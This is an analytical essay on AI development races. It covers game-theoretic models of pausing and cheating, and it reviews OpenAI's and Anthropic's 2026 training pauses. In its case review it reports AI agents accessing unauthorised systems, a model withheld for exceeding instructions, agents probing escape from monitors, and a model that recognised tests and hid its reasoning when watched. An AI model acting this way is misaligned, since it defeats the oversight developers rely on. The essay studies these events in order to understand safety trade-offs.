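The lead looks too short for the slowdown he hopes it will allow. In September 2026 he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A six-week delay uses up between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months, but an extra year would use up all of it. A slowdown that long would require China to slow down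 too, or restrictions that made the lead much longer.

The objection is strong against expecting short pauses to solve hard research problems, but weaker against pausing for testing and repair. In the earlier worked example, ten more days of testing raised the chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 behaviour from 63% to 95%. A few weeks is also enough time for a developer to close a hole in its sandbox, but not to learn how to make a model's goals reliably match human intentions. Several short pauses won't add up to a long one if each is used to test a different model.

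A long lead also gives a developer time but no reason to spend it on safety. In Hörner's model of an endless race, a firm that is far enough ahead invests more, hoping to get so far ahead that its rival can't catch up. And if developers believe that only the leader has time to be careful, each has a respectable reason to pursue the lead before being careful. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, arguing that its efforts to reach the front induce other companies to race.

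### What scientists lose by coming second

Nobody has measured what AI developers lose by being second, but Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have measured this for structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, whose dated records show when two teams were working on the same protein at once and which finished first.

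Scientists who come second in a race to publish lose some of the reward, but far from all of it. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), the losing teams received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. In an earlier version of the paper, Hill and Stein (2023) found that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all and concluded that the races are not winner-take-all.

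The scientists whom Hill and Stein surveyed greatly overestimated the danger of being scooped. They put their chance of being beaten to a result at 27%, when it was really 3%, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*. They also expected to lose 59% of their citations if scooped, nearly three times the true loss. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of about 16% of a project's citations by their estimates and about 0.6% in fact, so they overestimated the threat roughly 25-fold.

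In their other study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein examine how this fear affects the quality of research. They first model a scientist deciding how long to work on a project before publishing. More time improves the quality but raises the risk that someone else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them and do them worst.

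To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's promise from what scientists knew before they started, such as its type and how many papers others had written about it. Scientists were 60% more likely to race over proteins at the 90th percentile of promise than over those at the 10th. They also finished the more promising proteins more than two months sooner, with structures about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The archive measures quality objectively, by how well a structure fits the experimental data.

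The difficulty of solving promising proteins does not seem to fully explain why quality falls as promise rises. Adjusting for complexity made little difference to Hill and Stein's results. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which have less reason to race. These groups receive US government money to deposit a wide variety of structures, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. Quality fell less with promise in these groups than in the others, whereas difficulty alone should have produced the same decline in both.

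The closest parallel to cutting safety tests comes from a survey experiment across several fields of science. Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers believed a project faced. Researchers who believed the competition was intense expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Later teams usually corrected the poor work, but doing so was expensive. Improving a protein structure nearly always takes a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, and conclude that it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down.

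### Whether lower stakes slow anyone

These scientists rushed even though they lost little by coming second, so AI developers won't necessarily pause when a pause is cheap. They have to believe that it is cheap. Suppose the true cost is the $250 million in the invented example, and a developer exaggerates as the scientists did, making q nine times too high and K 2.8 times too high. It will then think the pause costs $1.46 billion, almost six times the true figure.

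Even a developer with accurate beliefs may not pause, because it weighs the cost against only its own benefit. The first team of biologists saved time by rushing, and other teams paid for the repeat experiments. Suppose a pause costs a developer $250 million and prevents $1 billion in expected harm, only a tenth of which would have fallen on the developer. The pause is well worth it for society, but the developer would be spending $250 million to save itself $100 million.

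The structural genomics groups are a more hopeful example, because their members had less to gain from being first and competition seems to have affected their work less. They may differ from other scientists in other ways, but the comparison suggests that lower stakes can change behaviour when they are built into a job. An AI company might lower the stakes through contracts that don't depend on being first, or through investors who agree in advance to a later release.

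The comparison with biology has limits. A scientist who loses a race can't win it later, whereas a developer gets another chance with its next model. That should make developers calmer about losing the lead, as should the fact that most of them have already experienced it. The fear of losing it for good is harder to correct. Scientists misjudged their chances badly even though their field had seen thousands of races. Frontier AI has never had a lock-in, so developers have no past cases to estimate q from, and they could be setting it too low as easily as too high.

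## When rivals who can always catch up will slow down together

A developer considering a pause has to guess what its rivals will do, and its own choice may change theirs. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it is very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down".

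Two economists, Fudenberg and Koh, have studied whether firms could slow down together without such an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) starts from this exchange and looks at firms that can stop only once and for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which followed two months later, lets firms slow down, pause and speed up again whenever they like, which is much closer to what AI developers do. In both papers, the race has no finish line and firms care only about their own profits.

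### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In the later model, each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which Fudenberg and Koh call racing. A firm's capability is the total distance it has covered, so it doesn't change during a pause. A safety threshold represents the capability that safety research and institutions can cope with at the time, and it rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. Firms that are pacing move along the threshold at speed g.

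There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk continues during a pause until the threshold rises to that firm's level.

A firm's profit at any moment is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. α measures how fast profit grows with the firm's own capability, and β measures how fast it falls as the rival's capability grows. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. Each firm's profit then grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time if both race, and about 1.6-fold if both pace.

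The firms have the same top speed, so the one behind can catch up only if the leader slows down. A leader that slows down for long enough while its rival races will lose its lead and can't regain it unless the rival then slows down.

### How much risk makes firms slow down

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of strategies that neither firm would want to change as long as the other keeps to its own. If two firms that are level and exactly on the threshold both race instead of pacing, each gains (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, but both face the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. With a constant hazard, pacing together is worth more than racing together only if the hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. Below that, either firm can do better than joint pacing by racing forever, whatever its rival does in reply.

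A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because its own progress slows while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. If its rival always races, a leader on the threshold will slow down only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 here. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

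The table applies this to three constant hazards. It gives the value of each course per unit of current profit, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas with a discount rate of 3.

| Hazard above the threshold | Chance of disaster in one unit of time | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.455 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.370 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
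| 1.2 | 70% | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

The real risk probably grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh reduce a changing risk to a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which racing forever from the threshold would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the changing risk. In one of their examples, the hazard starts at zero, passes 0.9 after about 0.28 units of racing and reaches 3.2 after one unit. The effective hazard is only 0.9, because the firm discounts later profits and may not survive long enough to face the later risk. A more patient firm gives more weight to the later risk, which makes it more willing to pace.

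Faster safety work also favours pacing, because firms then give up less growth when they pace. If the threshold rises at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and at a constant hazard of 0.7 the firms no longer both race forever. But AI might speed up capability research more than safety research. If the firms' top speed doubles while the threshold still rises at 0.5, the cutoffs rise to 1.5 and 3.0, and racing is the only outcome even at a hazard of 1.2.

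The risk of disaster must be very high before profit alone gives firms a reason to slow down. Suppose racing together would double both firms' profits every year, while pacing together would raise them by 40%. Racing then pays more unless the yearly chance of disaster is at least 30%. If the industry grew more slowly, so that racing raised profits by 20% and pacing by 10%, a yearly chance of about 8% would be enough to make pacing worthwhile. Profit alone is therefore least likely to hold firms back during a boom, which is when frontier developers have had to make these decisions.

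Firms also have to start pacing early. When two level firms are slightly above the threshold, both pause until it catches up, but when they are far above it, both race on. Firms give up growth and still face the risk while they wait, so a long pause can be worth less to them than racing. At a hazard of 0.7, a pause is better for the firms than racing only if it lasts no more than about 0.07 units of time, which is less than four weeks if a unit is a year. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is about ten weeks. These limits depend on the high discount rate, and halving the rate more than doubles the shorter one.

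### Why a leader refuses to go first

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a leader that is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. The effective hazard is 0.9, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed of 0.5, a racing rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then there is no risk, and the leader's profits stay flat because the gain from its own progress cancels the loss from its rival's.

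Whether it was right to slow down depends on what happens next. The values in the table are Fudenberg and Koh's, except the last, which follows from their formulas.

| What the leader does first | What both firms do after that | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Race | 0.3448 |
| Slows down until the rival catches up | Race | 0.3396 |
| Slows down until the rival catches up | Pace | 0.3699 |

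If the leader slows down and its rival keeps racing, the leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. If the rival then slows down too, the safety lasts and the leader ends up 7.3% better off. A leader unsure how its rival would respond would gain on average from slowing down if it thought there was at least a 17% chance that the rival would do the same. In the racing equilibrium, each firm is certain that the other will race, so neither tries slowing down.

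The leader also can't tell whether its rival intends to cooperate until the rival has caught up. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind races at full speed until it draws level, because the leader has less reason to wait for a slow follower. A rival that didn't intend to cooperate would do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that remember how the other has behaved. Each firm can pace as long as both have paced, and race forever once either departs from this. In the middle range, this threat is enough to sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. But firms can also cooperate in taking risks. If profits grow fast enough compared with the hazard and the discount rate, in some equilibria the firms take turns developing above the threshold. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they expose everyone else to the danger.

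### When a rival can't see the new model

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next add a deployment lag, which hides each new model from the rival for a while. They assume that a model earns money and creates risk only once the firm deploys it.

The lag lets a firm cheat by racing in secret while its rival is still pacing. By the end of the lag, it can build a lead of (1 − g) times the lag's length. The rival starts racing once it sees the new model but never catches up. In the running example, with a constant hazard of 0.7 and a lag of half a unit, cheating is worth 0.427 and pacing 0.400, so the rival's threat to race afterwards doesn't deter cheating.

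The next table gives the longest lag at which joint pacing can last, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's condition with the same numbers.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which both firms will pace |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They won't pace at any lag |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Claude Mythos Preview was still not public about four months after Anthropic began using it internally. If one unit of time in the mathematical model is a year, a four-month lag is too long for pacing to last at a hazard of 0.7, where the limit is about ten weeks, but short enough at 0.9, where the limit is about seven months.

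The lag was shorter for rivals, though. Anthropic announced the model in April, five to nine weeks after internal use began, and a rival can learn from an announcement alone that it has fallen behind. At a hazard of 0.7, that would be soon enough. Pacing depends on when rivals find out about a model, which can be long before anyone outside the developer can use it.

Some safety measures make the lag longer. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives the examples of Anthropic withholding Mythos and the US government delaying Claude Fable and restricting GPT-5.6. The essay argues that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use, because delay alone widens the gap between internal and public models. It accepts that criminals could misuse released models and that rivals could use them in their own research. A developer that has to delay a release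 could avoid part of this trade-off by telling others what the model can do while keeping it private.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, such as staff from METR who monitor research inside a company. To shorten the lag, these evaluators would have to report what they find quickly, and to rivals as well as regulators.

The assumption that risk begins at deployment is less convincing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that people could misuse a model inside the company, that the model could act against its developer's wishes, and that even storing a powerful model creates a risk of theft. If the hazard started with internal use, a cheating firm would face it before earning anything extra. In the example with a hazard of 0.7 and a lag of half a unit, the value of cheating would fall from 0.427 to about 0.30, well below the value of pacing.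 Internal risk therefore gives a firm a reason not to cheat, if it recognises the risk. If it doesn't, its secret race endangers everyone before anyone outside the firm knows about it.

### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm develops at full speed until it stops, after which it can never resume. The danger comes from developing new technology, not from using it, so it ends when both firms have stopped. A firm wants to continue as long as the percentage growth in profits from its own progress exceeds the hazard rate.

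Fudenberg and Koh derive lower and upper limits on how far the technology will advance when each firm immediately sees the other stop. It will go at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started, and no further than the point where a firm level with its rival would stop even if the rival never advanced again. A firm that stops at the upper limit knows that its rival will see this and choose to stop too, so neither has a reason to go on.

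Competition for market share can make these limits much higher. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises by about half with each unit of progress. If the two firms split the market evenly regardless of who is ahead, both limits are 1.0 units of progress, and the chance of disaster before then is 22%. If a firm that is one unit ahead takes 73% of the market, the limits are 1.9 and 3.5, and the chance of disaster is between 44% and 78%. Everyone can see everything in both cases, so the firms run the extra risk only because being ahead pays better.

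Firms may also keep racing if each learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Racing forever is worth 1.18 to a firm, stopping alone with no response from its rival is worth 0.74, and stopping together is worth 10. If the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

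That is a long delay, since disaster would arrive after one unit on average. Even at the 15-unit limit, the rival has only a one-in-16 chance of hearing the news in time. The first firm can accept those odds because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the firm were less patient, with a discount rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the average delay would have to be under 1.5 units to rule out racing forever.

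With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each wants to stop second so that it can gain on the other. The technology can therefore advance past the upper limit that applies when news is immediate. The overshoot shrinks towards zero as news gets faster.

### Trusting a rival to stop

Seeing what a rival does doesn't help much if the rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh allow that the other firm may be a "crazy" type that races whatever happens. In AI, this could be a developer that sincerely thinks the danger is negligible.

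With the same numbers and an average delay of two units, each firm races forever if it thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms might stop together immediately or never stop, because both are equilibria. Above 17%, a firm can benefit from stopping first even without coordination. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. The firms need very little trust in each other in this example, again because the reward for stopping together is so large.

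Faster news can also make cooperation harder. If news is slow, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped runs a serious risk, so it may prefer to stop at the agreed moment. Faster news makes waiting less risky, but if both firms wait, neither stops. At about 8% trust, the firms can stop together if the average delay is longer than 2.3 units. If it is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they always race. Below 0.56 units, news travels fast enough for one firm to stop first and expect the other to follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, though only when trust is very low.

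AI firms can restart after a pause, so their rivals can't be sure what they will do next. A permanent stop would remove that doubt, but the firm would give up a lot. A firm that can restart gives up less, and it can threaten to race again if its rival doesn't slow down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh expect that such threats could either persuade firms to stop earlier or prolong a race that would otherwise have ended.

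The two papers also differ in what happens to the danger after firms stop. *Racing to Ruin* briefly considers a risk that never goes away once firms have built the technology. A high but steady risk then restrains no one, because a firm faces it whether or not it stops. Only further increases in the risk give it a reason to stop. In the later model, the risk continues during a pause only until the safety threshold catches up, so high risk can restrain firms because they can escape it by waiting. Developers that doubt their safety research will ever catch up have less reason to wait.

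### How well the models fit frontier AI

Both papers model only two firms, while frontier AI has several. Adding firms to the model in *Racing to Ruin* needn't prevent a joint stop if every firm sees every decision immediately, because each remaining firm can still expect the others to follow. But trust is harder to sustain in larger groups. If a developer is 90% sure that each of four rivals will stop, and treats their decisions as independent, it is 66% sure that all four will.

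A third firm also makes it harder to slow down alone. Slowing down gives a leader on the threshold a period of safety because no other firm is at the frontier. If another firm is already level and keeps racing, the leader gives up growth and gets no safety in return. A leader with a small advantage would not stay alone at the frontier for long. If the leader had the same advantage that separated Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026, a rival moving at the frontier's usual pace would catch up in under four weeks if the leader stopped, and in under eight if it halved its speed.

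It's hard to say whether developers have equal top speeds. The best open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the frontier, a gap that Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This fairly steady lag suggests that their developers are moving about as fast as the leaders. The leaders seem less evenly matched, since OpenAI has regained the lead much faster than Anthropic has.

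Unequal speeds make cooperation harder. Suppose one firm in the running example can reach only 0.8 of the other's top speed. The faster firm's lead will grow if both race, so it will pace only if the constant hazard is at least 0.7, compared with 0.5 when the firms are equally fast. At a hazard of 0.6, two equally fast firms could pace together, but these two could not.

The assumption that everyone knows the risk is less realistic. Nobody can say exactly where the safety threshold is, and developers disagree about how dangerous it is to cross it. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.2 will race against one that puts it at 1.2, even if each can see the other's progress clearly. The more worried firm might still slow down while it is ahead, but once its rival has caught up, slowing down no longer keeps the frontier below the threshold. Firms might settle this disagreement by sharing evidence from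 tests and accidents, but not by monitoring each other's models.

Even two firms that agreed about the danger to society could set too low a figure for the hazard, because that figure counts only disasters that end their own profits. An attack that killed many people but left AI companies in business would not count. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would slow down more readily if they took these wider losses into account.

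The models also link the danger to the most capable firm, but AI systems behind the frontier can be dangerous too. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. If the leading developers pause, this kind of danger can keep growing as the followers improve. *Racing to Ruin* raises the related problem that, if the risk depends on how many firms are near the frontier, one firm's exit makes it safer for the others to continue, so they may race for longer.

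Lock-in would weaken these results the most. They assume that the firms' top speed stays the same however capable they become, so a rival that discovers cheating can at least stop the gap from growing. If better models made research faster, a secret lead would keep growing after the rival started to race, and the threat to race would lose most of its deterrent effect. A firm that expected to lock in its lead before anyone noticed would have no reason to fear retaliation.

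Safety progress may be less steady than Fudenberg and Koh assume. In their model, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. But a developer could use a pause to move safety researchers into urgent work and raise the threshold faster. A long pause could also slow some safety research, because that research depends on studying the newest models.

### What this means for the two arguments

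Neither model has a finish line, yet both have equilibria in which firms slow down or stop, so they don't support the claim that an endless race never lets anyone rest. But firms can also race forever, even when all of them would be better off pacing, if they believe that the others will race or that the danger is small. How often the lead changes hands plays no part in this. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a narrow lead makes the leader take more risk, but in the pacing equilibrium the firms end up level and stay safe, so a close race isn't necessarily dangerous.

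The models apply more directly to slower development than to shorter tests. A developer that tests one AI system while training the next may not lose any speed, in which case rivalry gives it no reason in these models to skip the tests. Tests that delay training or release work like a partial pause, and a developer may refuse them for the same reasons it would refuse a pause.

A developer may refuse to pause briefly even when it would lose little by doing so. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader would lose only 1.5% by slowing down, but it won't do so against a rival that always races, because it would gain even less than that.

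Firms can also lose a lot by slowing down even when a lead is worth little. Suppose β is only 0.2 in the running example, so a rival's progress barely hurts. The firms will then slow down together only once the hazard reaches 0.9, because they would mostly be giving up growth that both would have enjoyed. If β is 1.8, nearly all the gain from racing comes at the other firm's expense, and a hazard of 0.1 is enough. Developers that mainly take customers from each other therefore have more to gain from slowing down together than developers in a market that is growing for everyone.

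Transient leads help in one respect, because they make cheating less profitable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that races in secret keeps its extra lead forever. If its rival instead catches up as soon as it sees the new model, then with a hazard of 0.7 and a lag of half a unit, the value of cheating falls from 0.427 to 0.399, just below the value of pacing. The longest lag at which the firms will pace rises from 0.20 to about 0.51.

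How rivals catch up determines whether a leader loses less by slowing down alone when its lead is temporary. Suppose the leader in the earlier example, which is 0.1 ahead, will lose its lead after 0.2 units even if it races. If the rival catches up by copying the leader's model, racing is worth 0.327 to the leader and slowing down is worth 0.340, because a slower leader leaves less to copy. The leader then does better by slowing down, even if the rival never slows. But if the rival reaches the same capability through its own research, whatever the leader does, slowing down is worth only 0.295, because the leader falls behind and the rival takes the frontier above the threshold anyway.

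AI developers can catch up by training a model on the outputs of a better one, but those that take the lead from one another also do a great deal of their own research. A leader that pauses alone can therefore expect to slow the developers that copy it more than the ones most likely to overtake it.

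## What the pauses of 2026 cost the developers that made them

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work more than once in 2026, so models of the AI race can now be compared with real pauses. Four of the nine cases in the table below followed incidents in which AI agents reached systems or networks they were not meant to access. The largest identifiable loss of position was about nine weeks in first place, and most of the pauses seem to have set the developers back much less. But the developers mostly paused over problems they could fix quickly, so pauses over harder problems would probably set them back more.

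| What the developer did | When | Why | Where it stood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public | From 7 April | The model could find and exploit hidden software flaws | First on Epoch AI's index from 9 June, with Claude Fable 5 |
| Anthropic switched off Fable 5 | About 18 days in the summer | An order to block foreign nationals | Still first on Epoch AI's index |
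| OpenAI halted some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced 18 August | An incident in July | First on Epoch AI's index from 3 September, with GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same incident | Unclear, because the run was for a later model |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Incidents it reported in July | Lost first place on Epoch AI's index on 3 September |
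| OpenAI stopped training its frontier models and using them internally | 20 September to 1 October | An incident in September | Behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis' index |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour | New flagship on 17 November |
| Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models | Disclosed 30 November, no end date | Weak safeguards against misuse | Not over |
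| Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | From November to January or later | To improve security and alignment | Not over |

### Withholding one model and switching off another

Anthropic probably lost the most time in first place by withholding Mythos Preview. It revealed the model on 7 April, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, but gave only a few partners access. OpenAI then stayed first on Epoch AI's index until Fable 5 arrived nine weeks later. Epoch AI has no score for Mythos Preview, so it is uncertain whether the model would have led. If it would have, Anthropic gave up more time in first place than the seven weeks a leading model typically gets.

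A loss of customers is harder to find. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers by Ramp's count, even though hardly any of those customers could use Anthropic's best model. They were buying other Claude models, which the publicity about Mythos Preview may have helped to sell.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The Mythos Preview decision is a better example of giving up lead than of giving up revenue. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

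Anthropic had little choice about Fable 5, which was out of service for about 18 days when the company switched off its top models to comply with the order. This didn't affect Fable 5's rank, because Epoch AI compares test scores whether or not a model is on sale, but it must have affected revenue. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, so 18 days without any sales would have meant losing about $3.3 billion. The true figure is surely much lower, since only the top models were off and some customers will have used other Claude models or waited.

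A company that pauses training doesn't start losing money on the first day, as it would if it switched off a product, because its existing products stay on sale. Rodriguez makes this point about much larger slowdowns, arguing that if developers stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do today. User numbers are therefore a poor measure of what a training pause costs. Users who leave during one probably have some other reason, and any cost of the pause comes later, when the next model is late.

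### August, when both leaders stopped something

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt, following the July incident, to the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause.

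GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September and took the top score on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had been out of first place for 86 days, two days longer than its previous longest spell. If the halt delayed Astra by the full two weeks, OpenAI would have regained first place after 72 days without it. The halt probably caused a shorter delay, because OpenAI was also holding Astra back over the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and might not have released it any sooner.

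Astra's success does not show how much OpenAI lost by holding back its largest run. The run could not start until six days before Astra's release, far too late to contribute much to the model. If the hold did any damage, it was by delaying a later model. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for other reasons, which would make a delay of a few weeks from August very hard to detect.

OpenAI also benefited because its closest rival, Anthropic, had stopped some of its own work. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause applied to its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Anthropic didn't disclose the pause until 31 August, when OpenAI's halt had been public for almost two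 weeks. The two pauses very probably overlapped.

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August, which weakens this case as evidence that a developer can safely pause alone. When two leaders slow down for the same few weeks, neither gains much on the other, and the developers that could have benefited were further behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms slow down together because each expects the other to do so. The August slowdowns seem to have coincided by chance, because each company had its own incident to deal with.

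That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition which says that no developer can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI and Anthropic then paused without waiting for an agreement, but they only stopped certain kinds of training for a few weeks, while the petition is about the pace of AI development as a whole. The two companies paused, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

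Anthropic's most obvious cost was staff time. Axios reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, gave pretraining researchers safety work and paused work on new product features. If each engineer costs $1 million a year and the move lasted six weeks, their pay for that time comes to about $17 million, roughly what Anthropic earned every two hours in the third quarter. The features they would have built were presumably worth more, though nobody has estimated their value.

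Anthropic's growth slowed sharply that quarter, and the freeze on new features likely contributed. But some of its models were unpopular, and Fable 5's suspension probably reduced sales too. There is no good way to separate these effects from that of the pause.

OpenAI's revenue appears to have risen through its own pauses, if the published figures are right. The Business Times reported in mid-August 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion on 29 September. A rise of up to three quarters in less than seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two reports may not be measuring the same thing. Astra also went on sale between the two reports. At most, these figures show that sales did not collapse after the August halt.

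### Eleven days in September and a shelved release

OpenAI's next pause was shorter but covered more. After another incident, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and internal inference, which means running the models for its own staff and research. Both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

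Stopping internal use may have set OpenAI back more per day than stopping training did, because its agents do about three days of work for each day its human researchers do. If all those agents ran on the frontier models, the company temporarily lost up to three quarters of its research labour. The loss was probably much smaller, since staff could presumably use older models, and a day of an agent's work may be less valuable than a day of a researcher's. At its recent pace, the frontier advances about 0.4 points on Epoch AI's index in 11 days.

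OpenAI's pause also had some benefit for the company. It had teams of AI agents test its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, which it then fixed. OpenAI also concluded that agents had no easy way to escape without its monitors noticing, though this is its own judgement. On 22 October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

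OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. That delay was longer than the pause itself. A rival that wanted to match the pause could not have known from public statements when to resume its own training. If developers are going to slow down because others do, they need to hear about the end of a pause as promptly as the start.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The model scored 58 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 53 for Astra earlier in the month. OpenAI therefore lost its share of first place during the pause, but not because of it. Anthropic must have had Opus 5.5 nearly ready before OpenAI stopped, and OpenAI could hardly have produced an answer in two days. Comparing rankings from just before and just after the pause would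 wrongly suggest that the pause caused the loss.

Halting GPT-6.1 Astra is more likely to have weakened OpenAI's competitive position. The company stopped the model's rollout over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had planned a public release in October, and TecAdmin dates the company's next flagship to 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the planned release. By then Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' index and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on Arena, though Arena users had barely had time to vote on the new OpenAI model.

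In early September, OpenAI had been first on one index and tied for first on another, so this looks like a real decline. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra probably would not have prevented it. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, and customers who give an AI agent access to their files and accounts have good reason to avoid one that exceeds its instructions. The pause should be judged against what OpenAI would have earned from the model, which could have been a net loss after counting any harm to customers.

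### Why the pauses were short

Most of the pauses that ended did so because the developer had fixed something. Anthropic required each team it reassigned in the summer to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. OpenAI restarted training in October after fixing the flaws its agents had found. This approach works well for holes in a test environment, because engineers can find them, close them and try again to break out.

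The same approach works badly when nobody knows how to fix the problem, or even how to measure it. Rodriguez says that after the August halt, Astra recognised around half of the safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Another two weeks probably wouldn't have settled the question. Inventing better tests might have taken many months, and waiting that long would have cost OpenAI far more than any decision it made that summer.

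The finished pauses are a biased sample. They were short because the developers could fix the problems quickly, and the developers lost little partly because the pauses were short. They are good evidence that a developer can stop for a few weeks to repair its security without losing much, but far weaker evidence about a pause for alignment research.

The incidents also make it harder to work out how much the developers lost by pausing. A company that has just had an incident can't carry on as though nothing had happened, because it has to find out what went wrong and reassure customers and governments. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have suffered some of their August and September losses in some form even without a pause. A developer that stops before anything has gone wrong has more to lose by comparison, because it could otherwise have continued as normal.

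### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is the closest thing so far to a test of that situation. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei described the delay as proactive and said no safety or security incident had triggered it. He announced several measures at once, and some early reports confused them with one another. The delay of at least six weeks applies to the start of pretraining, which has moved from November to January.

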